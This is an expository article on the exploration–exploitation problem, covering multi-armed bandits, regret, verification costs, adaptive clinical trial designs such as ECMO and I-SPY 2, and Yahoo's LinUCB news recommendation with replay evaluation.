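# Exploration and exploitation in learning agents, and the checking of new knowledge before use

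## What exploring, exploiting and verifying mean

The exploration–exploitation problem arises when a person or program must act on incomplete knowledge and can learn only from what it tries. Exploring means acting to gain information, even though this may reduce immediate reward. Exploiting means doing what currently seems best. A doctor choosing between two treatments faces this problem, as does a news site choosing headlines. Statisticians have worked on it since 1933, at first with clinical trials in mind, where exploring can mean giving a patient the weaker treatment. Today it is a central problem of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

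Once an agent has found something that looks good, it must also decide how much evidence to require before relying on it. Verification is a test that a newly found option, rule or skill must pass before the agent relies on it. The verifier is whatever carries out the test, such as a statistical threshold, a program, a person or another model. Testing uses trials from the same budget as the rest of exploration.

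### Two options and 10,000 choices

The simplest formal version is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the basic model in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each round, it picks one arm and collects a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. It learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given in that round.

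Take two arms. Arm A succeeds half the time and arm B six times in ten, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The agent knows neither rate. It has 10,000 choices to make, and this number is its horizon, the span over which anything it learns can still pay off. Someone who knew the rates would choose B every time and collect 6,000 successes on average. Regret is the shortfall against that benchmark:

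R(T) = μ\*·T − (the sum of the true average rewards of the arms chosen),

where μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, here 0.6. Each choice of A adds 0.1 to the regret, so an agent that never leaves A ends up about 1,000 successes short.

The agent cannot compute its own regret, because that requires the true rates. Regret is a measure for the analyst, who mostly cares how fast it grows. If it grows in proportion to T (linear regret), the average loss per choice stays the same. If it grows more slowly, the average loss shrinks towards zero.

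### Why pure exploitation can fail for good

Under the greedy rule, the agent tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the higher average so far. A succeeds on its first trial with probability 0.5 and B fails on its first with probability 0.4, so in one run out of five the agent starts with an average of 1 for A and 0 for B. A's average then drifts down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, so the agent never tries B again and B's average stays at 0. If both arms fail at first and the agent breaks ties at random, it keeps choosing whichever arm succeeds first, which is A in about 45% of such cases. Together, these two cases leave the agent choosing A permanently in at least 29% of runs.

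The greedy rule can get trapped even when one arm is much better than the other. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) shows that with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the rule misses the better arm at least 1% of the time.

More time does not help either, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) explain why in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They define a decoy as another possible world that matches the real one for the arm the agent is stuck on, but in which that arm is the best. In the example, a world where A succeeds at 0.5 and B at 0.4 is a decoy. An agent that always plays A learns A's rate perfectly but never sees evidence against the decoy. For any finite set of possible worlds, they prove that the greedy rule achieves sublinear regret from every starting sample if and only if no decoy exists. If the agent knew beforehand that the two rates add up to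 1.1, learning A's rate would reveal B's, and the greedy agent would switch to B. But almost any sensible algorithm succeeds on a problem without decoys, so this success is not a strong reason to prefer the greedy rule.

Jedor and colleagues show, in theory and in simulations, that the greedy rule often beats algorithms that explore on purpose when there are many arms and a short horizon. The greedy rule soon settles on one of many nearly best arms, while the other algorithms are still trying them out. This result doesn't apply to a problem with two arms and 10,000 choices.

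The simplest repair is to force some exploration. An epsilon-greedy agent picks an arm at random for a fixed share ε of its choices and follows the greedy rule for the rest. With ε = 0.1, random picks alone give each arm about 500 trials over the 10,000 choices, however badly it started, and that is almost always enough to put B's average ahead of A's. But half the random picks land on A even after the agent has found the better arm, so it keeps losing an average of 0.005 successes per choice, or 50 over 10,000 choices and 500 over 100,000. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) derives the general result that with a fixed ε the loss per choice settles at a constant, so total regret is again linear, though with a gentler slope.

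One fix is to explore less as the agent learns more. Slivkins lowers ε roughly in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of choices so far. Regret then grows no faster than about t^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

### Testing first, then committing

A more natural plan, and a common one when companies compare two website layouts, is explore-then-commit. The agent tries each arm m times and then plays the better-looking arm for all remaining choices. Its expected regret in the example has two parts:

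0.1·m + 0.1·(10,000 − 2m)·P(wrong arm).

The first part is the loss from testing A m times, and the second is the loss from committing to A by mistake. The difference between the two observed averages has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √((0.25 + 0.24)/m), or 0.7/√m. Under the normal approximation, P(wrong arm) is therefore the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√m/7.

| Trials per arm (m) | Lost while testing | Chance of committing to A | Expected loss afterwards | Total regret |
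|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 325 | 326 |
| 50 | 5 | 16% | 155 | 160 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.7% | 75 | 85 |
| 275 | 27.5 | 0.9% | 8.4 | 36 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.07% | 0.6 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0003% | under 0.01 | 100 |

In this example, testing too little loses more successes than testing too much. An agent that cuts the test from 275 trials to 100 loses 49 successes, while one that extends it to 500 loses 15. An agent unsure how long to test should therefore test for longer here.

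The minimum is at about 275. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) derives a formula for the best test length when rewards are normally distributed, which gives 279 when rescaled to these two arms. The best m grows much more slowly than the number of choices, from about 100 for 1,000 choices to about 685 for a million.

These figures assume a gap of 0.1, but the agent doesn't know the gap. If B's true rate were 0.52, the best test would take about 1,300 trials per arm. Garivier and colleagues call fixed-length tests "hopeless" when the gap is unknown, because there is no reasonable way to set the length in advance. A sequential test doesn't need a preset length, because it stops as soon as the evidence crosses a threshold. It also needs fewer samples on average, even when the gap is known. To hold the chance of error to δ for a gap Δ and rewards of unit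 variance, a fixed-length test needs about (4/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) samples, and a sequential test needs on average a quarter of that.

Committing to one arm adds regret because the agent can't switch if that arm later disappoints. When the gap Δ is unknown, Garivier and colleagues prove that the regret of any good explore-then-commit strategy grows at least as fast as 4·ln(T)/Δ, while strategies that never commit achieve 2·ln(T)/Δ. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the same lower bound and points out that it holds only if the sampling before the commitment follows a fixed pattern, such as strict alternation. Otherwise an algorithm could put off committing for ever and still count as explore-then-commit.

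### What a verified answer costs

How many trials does it take to be sure of a success rate? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. In the form that Chan (2020) gives in lecture slides, the chance that the average of m independent trials misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). (This ε is a margin of error and has nothing to do with the exploration share above.) Setting that chance to δ and solving for m gives

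m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 then takes 265 trials, 0.05 takes 1,060, and 0.01 takes 26,492. Halving the error quadruples the number of trials. Raising the confidence adds far fewer, since going from 99% to 99.9% at an error of 0.1 increases the number only from 265 to 381.

To separate 0.5 from 0.6 this way, the agent would need to estimate each rate to within 0.05, which takes 1,060 trials per arm. That is almost four times the best number in the table, 275, where the chance of a wrong choice was already below 1%. Hoeffding's bound requires more trials because it must hold even for the worst possible distribution of rewards, and because it is used here to guarantee the accuracy of both estimates, when the agent only needs to know which rate is higher.

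A test can also be too strict for the time available. Slivkins describes an elimination algorithm that alternates between two arms until their confidence intervals (the ranges that very probably contain the true rates) no longer overlap, then drops the lower arm. With his setting for 10,000 rounds, each interval extends √(2·ln(10,000)/n) on either side of the average after n trials. For a gap of 0.1, the intervals separate only after about 7,400 trials of each arm, which is more than 10,000 rounds allow. In nearly every run, the agent would alternate to the end and lose 500 successes. The algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than explore-then-commit, with regret growing roughly as √T instead of T^(2/3), but at this scale the constant factors outweigh the slower growth.

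Any test of new knowledge can accept something wrong (false acceptance, or a type I error) or reject something right (false rejection, or a type II error). Suppose an agent has a familiar option that succeeds half the time. It tries a new one 100 times and adopts it if it succeeds at least 55 times. A new option that also succeeds half the time will be adopted 18% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% will be rejected 13% of the time. Raising the threshold to 60 successes cuts false acceptance to 3% but raises false rejection to 46%. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, whereas more trials can reduce both. With 400 trials and a threshold of 220, the rates fall to about 3% and 2%.

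The greedy agent gets stuck because it wrongly rejects an arm after a single trial. In a bandit, false rejection is harder to undo than false acceptance, because the agent collects no more data about an arm it has rejected. If it wrongly accepts an arm, it keeps playing it, and the results can reveal the mistake as long as the agent keeps looking at them. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, conclude that an algorithm should never discard a possibly optimal decision based on a few samples. No choice in a bandit does lasting damage, but where a single bad action can wreck a machine or harm a patient, false acceptance may be the error that the agent never gets to correct.

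### Earning while learning, and finding the best

Low regret is the right aim when every trial counts, but not when only the final answer matters. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two cases. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants themselves need the cure, so each poor treatment is a loss. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a cream cares only about the one it will sell, and testing a poor formula in the laboratory costs no more than testing a good one.

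The second aim is called best-arm identification. In the fixed-confidence version, the agent uses as few trials as possible to identify the best arm with a set level of confidence, say 99%. In the fixed-budget version, the number of trials is set in advance, and the agent tries to minimize its chance of choosing the wrong arm. A related measure is simple regret, the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the one the agent finally recommends.

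The two aims conflict. Bubeck and colleagues prove, for three or more arms with success-or-failure rewards, that the smaller the guaranteed regret during the trials, the larger the simple regret must be in the worst case. An agent that earns well tries the weaker arms only about ln(n) times in n rounds, so its evidence about them builds up slowly. Its chance of a bad final recommendation falls only as a power of n, whereas equal sampling of all arms makes that chance fall exponentially. This applies to the standard methods for earning while learning, such as upper confidence bounds (choosing the arm with the highest plausible value) and Thompson sampling (choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best). *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) explains that identification needs enough exploration to rule out the alternatives, while low regret favors early exploitation.

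The table above shows the same conflict. Earnings are highest with 275 trials per arm, but 1,000 trials per arm would cut the chance of naming the wrong arm from about 1 in 110 to about 3 in a million. The theorem describes the long run, however. Bubeck and colleagues also find that, for small and moderate numbers of rounds, some strategies built for low regret recommend better arms than equal sampling does, because they don't waste trials on plainly bad arms.

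### States, delayed rewards and rules

Pulling an arm doesn't change a slot machine, but in most tasks an action changes the situation, as a move in a game changes the position, and the reward may come much later. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy with a high total reward without knowing the probabilities in advance. The bandit is the special case without states, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as one of the simplest reinforcement learning problems.

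Exploration is harder in problems with multiple states, because the agent must reach a state where an action is available before it can try that action. For example, suppose a corridor has 20 junctions, each with a left and a right door. One door leads on, the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that chooses at random gets through once in about a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Epsilon-greedy doesn't help, because every action has an average reward of zero until the first success. Once the agent receives a reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it.

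Foster and Rakhlin describe the theory of exploration as essentially complete for problems with one decision per round, at least for worst-case questions, but as a research frontier for problems that unfold over many steps. They also consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice and what role it will play as systems increasingly start from powerful pre-trained models.

In such worlds the knowledge under test is often a rule, a statement about how the environment works, such as "the red key opens the red door". A language model on its own only turns text into text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The agent's harness is the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*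 (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, what it stores and when checks run.

A harness can verify a guess in a separate run. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), an agent receives a guess about a hidden rule and enters a fresh copy of the simulated science task that the guess came from. It takes actions that would support or refute the guess, may revise it along the way, and ends by accepting or rejecting it. The agent never sees the official score, and it is instructed not to finish the original task unless doing so tests the guess. This is like the cosmetics company's test phase, in which earnings don't count. But the trials are not repeated draws from one fixed distribution, so Hoeffding's formula can't be used to calculate how many are enough, and the model decides that itself.

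## Clinical trials that shift patients toward the better treatment

A doctor has to treat the next patient even when there is little evidence on which of two treatments works better. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that can't wait for more, though he accepted that an argument built on a few observations is open to serious objection. Much of the later dispute about clinical trials concerns this difference between evidence good enough to act on and evidence good enough to convince others.

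Thompson proposed assigning more patients to the more promising treatment while the results are still coming in. In the modern form of his rule, Thompson sampling, each patient receives a treatment with a probability equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best one. Statisticians use the term response-adaptive randomization for all designs that use earlier patients' results to change the odds of receiving each treatment.

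### Thompson's rule, patient by patient

Suppose treatments A and B each succeed or fail, with unknown success rates. The rule starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the doctor believes about each rate before seeing any results. A uniform prior, which is the Beta(1, 1) distribution, treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After a treatment has s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule turns its prior into Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which narrows around the observed rate as results accumulate.

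For each new patient, a computer draws one random rate from A's distribution and one from B's. The patient gets the treatment with the higher draw, and the outcome then updates that treatment's distribution. A treatment wins the draw exactly as often as it is probably the better one, so nobody has to calculate that probability. With few patients, though, the calculation is easy:

- At the start the two distributions are identical, so A's probability is 1/2.
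- The first patient gets A and recovers. A's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), with density 2p, while B's is still uniform. If A's rate is p, B's rate is lower with probability p. The probability that A is better is therefore ∫ p·2p dp = 2/3.
- The second patient gets B, which had a probability of 1/3, and the treatment fails. B's distribution becomes Beta(1, 2), and its rate is now below p with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The integral ∫ 2p·(2p − p²) dp gives A a probability of 5/6.

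The greedy rule would give B to no more patients after these two results. Thompson sampling still gives B to the next patient with probability 1/6, and a success there would raise that probability for the following patient. Exploration decreases as evidence builds, without a fixed share of exploration or a test length set in advance. Thompson sampling has no built-in criterion for concluding that one treatment is better, so anyone who needs a verdict has to add a separate test.

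*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviews nearly 90 years of argument over trial designs that shift patients toward the better treatment. Thompson sampling keeps regret as low as any method can in the long run, and it is very popular in machine learning. Partly because of a trial with twelve babies, medical researchers still rarely use it.

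### Eleven babies on one treatment, one on the other

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial of ECMO in newborns with severe respiratory failure. They assigned treatments using a rule called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. In its simplest version, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctor draws a ball, gives the treatment it represents and puts the ball back. A success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other.

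All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one baby who received conventional treatment died. In the simplest urn, these twelve outcomes would leave 13 balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.

With uniform priors, Thompson's calculation gives a probability of 90/91, or 99%, that ECMO is better. That is a strong reason to put the next baby on ECMO. But a simple significance test gives a weaker answer. If the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve babies was going to die on either, that baby would be the only one on conventional treatment in 1 case out of 12. This is a false-positive risk of 8%, when confirmatory trials usually allow 5% or 2.5%. (The count treats the 11-to-1 split as fixed, which it wasn't.)

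A more serious weakness is that all the evidence about conventional treatment comes from one baby. With a uniform prior, that baby's death leaves a 95% range of about 1% to 84% for the survival rate on conventional treatment. If that baby was sicker than the others, no analysis could separate the effect of the illness from the effect of the treatment. The trial is an extreme case of the conflict between getting good outcomes for patients during a trial and identifying the best treatment. Doctors also objected to how both this trial and its successor handled randomization and consent, according to *Pediatric ECMO Research*.

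*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that in the second trial, in Boston, 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. It also cites a later analysis by Mugford and colleagues of four studies, in which 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% without it. So Bartlett's conclusion was right, although the gap was 33 percentage points, not the 100 his twelve babies suggested. The Boston trial made the case for ECMO more convincing, but four babies died after being assigned to conventional treatment, which by the 99% calculation was already very probably worse.

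Robertson and colleagues blame the controversy for roughly 20 years in which few trials adapted their odds. A 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine was one exception. It also used the urn, and it began with a burn-in period so that the control group would not end up too small.

### I-SPY 2 and the decision to graduate a drug

I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, tests several experimental drugs at once and uses Thompson's idea only to look for promising ones. It adjusts the odds of getting each drug separately for groups of patients with different biomarkers (measurable features of the tumor), so a drug that seems to work for one group goes more often to patients in that group. Robertson and colleagues consider the trial's main feature to be how drugs move through it. A drug can "graduate" or drop out, and new drugs can join while the trial is running.

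To graduate, a drug needs a predicted chance of at least 85% of succeeding in a later confirmatory trial. This is a stricter requirement than an 85% chance of being better than the control, because the prediction must account for chance variation in the later trial's results as well as uncertainty about the drug's true effect.

Suppose that 24 of 40 patients respond to a new drug and 16 of 40 to the standard one. With uniform priors and a normal approximation, the new drug has about a 96% probability of being better. But it has only about a 74% chance of passing a confirmatory trial with 150 patients per group and the usual 2.5% limit on false positives, so it doesn't graduate. If 26 patients had responded to the new drug and 14 to the standard one, that chance would rise to about 93% and the new drug would graduate.

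A drug that graduates from I-SPY 2 still has to pass the confirmatory trial, with new patients. If a useless drug graduates, it goes through another trial and more participants are exposed to it, but it doesn't reach ordinary patients on the I-SPY 2 evidence alone. A good drug that drops out may never be tested again. The forecast also depends on the next trial resembling the first, so it is much less informative about a trial that enrolls different patients or measures survival instead of tumor response.

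This differs from explore-then-commit because the assignment odds keep changing during the search, and the commitment depends on fresh data. An adaptive trial that splits patients unevenly between treatments can still be useful for choosing what to test next.

### The case against adapting, and the replies

In 2020, the statistician Peter Thall advised anyone offered response-adaptive randomization for a comparative trial to "Just Say No." One of his objections is that a run of bad luck can shift the odds of assignment toward the worse treatment. In simulations of 200-patient trials, Thall and colleagues found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one.

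Robertson and colleagues reply that this depends heavily on the method, the size of the trial and the gap between treatments. They simulated 10,000 trials of each design, with treatment success rates of 25% and 35%. In the table, a "wrong-way split" means the worse treatment got more patients than the better one, by over 10% of the trial's size.

| Allocation method | Successes, 200 patients | Wrong-way split | Successes, 654 patients | Wrong-way split |
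|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Biased coin | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Always the better treatment | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

A coin toss also produces wrong-way splits, and when the better treatment's rate is above about 40%, it produces them more often than any of the adaptive methods tested. Thall and Wathen's damped version raises each treatment's probability of being best to a power c and rescales the results to add up to 1. With c = 1/2, a probability of 5/6 for A becomes 69%. In the table's version, c rises from nearly 0 at the start of the trial to 1/2 at the end, so early luck has little influence.

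Shifting patients toward the better treatment can reduce a trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The 654-patient trial has 80% power if the groups are the same size. Thompson sampling splits the patients about 557 to 97 on average, and the smaller group makes the comparison much less precise. By the standard formula, a trial with that split has about 54% power.

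Designers can instead choose a split that preserves statistical power. Failures at a given power are fewest when the share of patients on the better treatment is √p₁/(√p₀ + √p₁), where p₁ is its success rate and p₀ the other's. The biased coin in the table targets this share, which is 54% here, so it gains only three successes over a coin toss, while Thompson sampling gains 24. In a two-treatment trial, preserving power means giving up most of the benefit to participants.

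Designing a trial only for statistical power can harm patients. When the success rates are 70% and 90%, the split that maximizes power gives the better treatment to only 40% of patients, because results from the worse treatment vary more and more data is needed to measure its success rate.

Adaptation is more useful when a trial has several treatments, because it can shift patients from the poor ones to the promising ones. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which adaptive designs had more power than designs that drop treatments at set stages, when one drug among several was effective. In other simulations, with five treatments, common adaptive methods were much less likely to select a superior one. Performance depends heavily on whether the design keeps enough patients in the control group, since every drug is compared with it.

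Patients or background care may change during a trial, which is called drift. If the odds of being assigned each treatment also change, drift can create a false difference between treatments. Suppose two treatments are equally effective, and the recovery rate on both is 40% among the first 100 patients and 60% among the next 100. The first 100 are split evenly, but after some lucky early results the new treatment gets 80 of the second 100. On average, 68 of its 130 patients recover (52%), against 32 of 70 on the old one (46%). The new treatment looks six or seven points better only because a larger share of its patients joined in the second half, when the recovery rate was higher.

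Robertson and colleagues describe a set of 100-patient simulations in which the damped method had a false-positive rate of about 9% with no drift and almost 15% when success rates rose by 24 points. With the same drift, the rate for a method designed to maximize participants' benefit rose from 5% to almost 25%, while the rate for the power-protecting split stayed just above 5%. Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes the false difference in the example, but such corrections usually reduce power. The defenders add that drift has to be large to do serious damage, which is somewhat reassuring for a short trial but much less so for a trial that runs for years or takes place during an epidemic.

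### Who bears the cost of exploring

Supporters of adaptive trials mostly argue that they are more ethical because fewer participants get the worse treatment. Some critics answer that uneven odds are themselves unethical, because once a trial favors one treatment, it should not give anyone the other. Robertson and colleagues point out that the usual ethical standard, clinical equipoise, requires honest disagreement among experts but not a 50–50 split of opinion. People who join late still have better odds of getting the better treatment than people who join early, whose results make the improvement possible. This is difficult to explain to patients when asking for their consent.

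Whether Thompson sampling benefits patients overall depends on the patient horizon, the number of people inside and outside the trial whom its result will affect. In the 654-patient example, Thompson sampling gains 24 successes during the trial but lowers the power from 80% to about 54%. Suppose that future patients get the better treatment only if the trial detects the difference. Each future patient is then 26 percentage points less likely to get a treatment whose success rate is 10 points higher, an average loss of 0.026 successes per patient. By this rough estimate, the losses exceed the gain when there are more than about 900 future patients.

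The case for shifting patients toward the better treatment during a trial is much stronger for a rare childhood cancer than for coronary artery disease, because a large share of all patients with the cancer may be in the trial. Nearly everyone with coronary artery disease is outside the trial, so a clear answer about which treatment is better matters most.

A larger trial can ease the conflict. If the average Thompson split stayed the same, a trial of about 1,210 patients would restore 80% power. About 180 of them would get the worse treatment, compared with 327 in the trial with equal allocation. But the larger trial would take longer, so patients outside it would wait longer for the result.

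### The regulators' drafts of 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits adaptive trials but requires sponsors, the companies or institutions that run them, to defend the design. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from an international council of regulators and drug companies, concentrates on confirmatory trials. Under the draft, sponsors who want to adapt the odds of assigning patients to each treatment should specify the method in advance, control false positives and deal with drift. One option is to change the odds only once or a few times and combine the results from each stage using weights fixed beforehand. The draft discourages the non-randomized version of play-the-winner, partly because doctors could predict the next assignment.

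It also warns that a less effective treatment might be safer, and that an algorithm that assigns patients by effectiveness alone could leave too few on that treatment to tell. Sponsors should generally limit the number of adaptations at the confirmatory stage and should not use them to replace earlier exploratory trials. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones.

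In January 2026 the FDA published a draft on Bayesian methods, including their use for a trial's main conclusion. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), sponsors need explicit success criteria and well-justified priors, and must show in advance, often by simulation, how the design would perform. A 99% probability like the one from the ECMO data would therefore not be enough by itself. The FDA said in its announcement that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients to study.

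The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 covers how much confirmation a drug needs. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* describes a change in the norm from two trials to one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Another legal commentary, Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*, finds no explicit single-trial default in the draft. The additional evidence may include early-phase clinical data, so some results from the search for a promising drug could also count toward its approval.

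## Choosing news articles at Yahoo with upper confidence bounds

Showing a reader a dull headline does much less harm than giving a patient a weak treatment, so a news site can explore more freely than a hospital. But its options keep changing. In 2009, editors at Yahoo refreshed the pool of articles for the company's front page every hour, and the pool held about 20 candidates at a time for the most prominent spot. Researchers there gave each article a bonus based on how uncertain they were about it, an idea that is easiest to see in an algorithm called UCB1.

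### A bonus for uncertainty

Optimism under uncertainty means treating each option as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. If the option really is that good, the agent gains by choosing it. If it isn't, the agent finds out and lowers its estimate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into a simple rule. UCB1 tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest score:

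average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm and t is the number of choices it has made in total.

Suppose one arm has succeeded 60 times in 100 trials and another 5 times in 10, so t is 110. The first arm scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91, and the second scores 0.50 + 0.97 = 1.47. UCB1 picks the second arm, although its average is lower. If that arm keeps succeeding half the time, its score falls below the first arm's after about 48 more trials, and the agent goes back to the first.

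The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that an arm's true rate lies above its score is at most 1/t⁴, which is less than one in 100 million here. An arm's bonus grows slowly while the agent ignores it, because t keeps rising and n doesn't. UCB1 therefore never rejects an arm permanently, whereas the greedy rule can.

Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 picks an arm whose true rate is Δ below the best at most about 8·ln(n)/Δ² times in n choices. In the earlier example, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and 10,000 choices, this limit is about 7,400 picks of the worse arm. Random choice would make fewer, so the guarantee is useless here, though UCB1 does much better than its guarantee. If each arm's average equals its true rate, the two arms' scores are equal when the worse arm has had about 880 trials, for a loss of 88 successes. The best fixed-length test loses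 only 36, but its designer has to know the gap between the rates beforehand.

In simulations of 100,000 choices, Auer and colleagues usually got the best results from an epsilon-greedy rule whose exploration shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But they had to tune it to each problem, and its performance fell quickly when they tuned it poorly. A version of UCB1 that also estimates how much each arm's rewards vary did about as well in most cases without tuning, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

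### How much exploration is unavoidable

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no algorithm can do well on every bandit problem without trying each inferior arm a certain number of times. As n grows, the expected number of trials of an inferior arm j must satisfy

E[Tⱼ(n)] ≥ ln(n) / D(pⱼ‖p\*).

Here pⱼ is the arm's reward distribution, p\* is the best arm's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly you can tell from samples of one distribution that they don't come from the other. For success rates p and q, it equals p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is 0.0204 for rates of 0.5 and 0.6.

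After T trials of the inferior arm, the chance that a better arm would have produced such poor results is roughly e^(−T·D). An agent with n choices ahead of it can't let that chance be much larger than 1/n, since wrongly rejecting a better arm could lower its reward on nearly every remaining choice. So T·D has to reach about ln(n), which is where the logarithm comes from.

In the example, the formula gives about 451 trials of the worse arm in 10,000 choices and 677 in a million. Exploration never stops, but its share of choices falls from 4.5% to 0.07%. Arms that are nearly as good as the best need the most trials, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. The bound describes the long run and covers only algorithms that work for any success rates. It doesn't cover an agent that always picks A, which has no regret when A happens to be best.

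A news site that treated every reader as a separate bandit problem would have to explore all over again for each one. It can explore much less if what it learns from one reader also applies to similar readers.

### LinUCB and the 12.5% gain

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated each article as an arm and each click as a reward of 1. They also gave the agent a description of the reader before each choice. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the best arm can differ from one reader to the next. They started with over 1,000 facts about each reader, such as age, location and past activity on Yahoo, and reduced them to six numbers. Five measure how closely the reader resembles each of five typical groups, and the sixth is always 1.

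Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that the chance of a click is a weighted sum of these numbers, with separate weights for each article. It estimates the weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps weights close to zero when there is little data. For a reader with features x, article a scores

xᵀθₐ + α·√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x),

where θₐ holds the estimated weights, Aₐ summarizes the features of everyone who has already seen the article, and α sets how much the agent explores. To see what the second term does, suppose that each reader belongs entirely to one group, and leave out the constant sixth number. The bonus is then α/√(1 + n), where n counts the readers from that group who have seen the article. An article that 999 sports fans and 3 investors have seen gets a bonus of about 0.03α for the next sports fan and 0.5α for the next investor.

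A hybrid version adds 36 features that combine the reader's characteristics with the article's. All articles share the weights on these features, so clicks on one article also improve the estimates for similar ones.

Li and colleagues tuned each method on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009 and tested it on about 36 million visits from the week of 3–9 May. They divided the traffic into a learning group, where the agent explores, and a deployment group, where it always shows the article that currently looks best. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles.

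| Method | Deployment group | Learning group | Deployment group, 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy with reader features | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB with reader features | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| Hybrid LinUCB | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

The widely reported gain of 12.5% is the increase from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of it comes from the features, since epsilon-greedy gains 10.8% when it uses them too, and UCB without them gains nothing. Confidence bounds matter more in the learning group, where UCB without features beats epsilon-greedy by 18% because it wastes fewer visits on clearly unpopular articles. They also matter more when data are scarce. With 1% of the data, hybrid LinUCB beats featureless epsilon-greedy by 20%, while epsilon-greedy with the same hybrid features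 gains only 9%.

### Testing a policy on old clicks

Li and colleagues got all these figures by replay evaluation, without showing LinUCB's choices to readers. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the method in more detail. Replay evaluation requires a log of visits in which the site chose articles at random. The new policy goes through the log one visit at a time and picks an article for each reader. If it picks the article the reader saw, the evaluator counts the click or non-click and lets the policy learn from it. Otherwise the evaluator skips the visit, because nobody knows how the reader would have responded to the policy's choice.

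Because the logged choice was random, a match doesn't depend on who the reader was or whether they clicked. The matched visits are therefore a fair sample of the visits the policy would get in live use, if visits are independent and readers' behavior doesn't change. With 20 articles, one visit in 20 matches on average, so a log of 40 million visits gives about 2 million matches. If 5% of readers click, that is enough to estimate a fixed policy's click rate to within about 0.03 percentage points.

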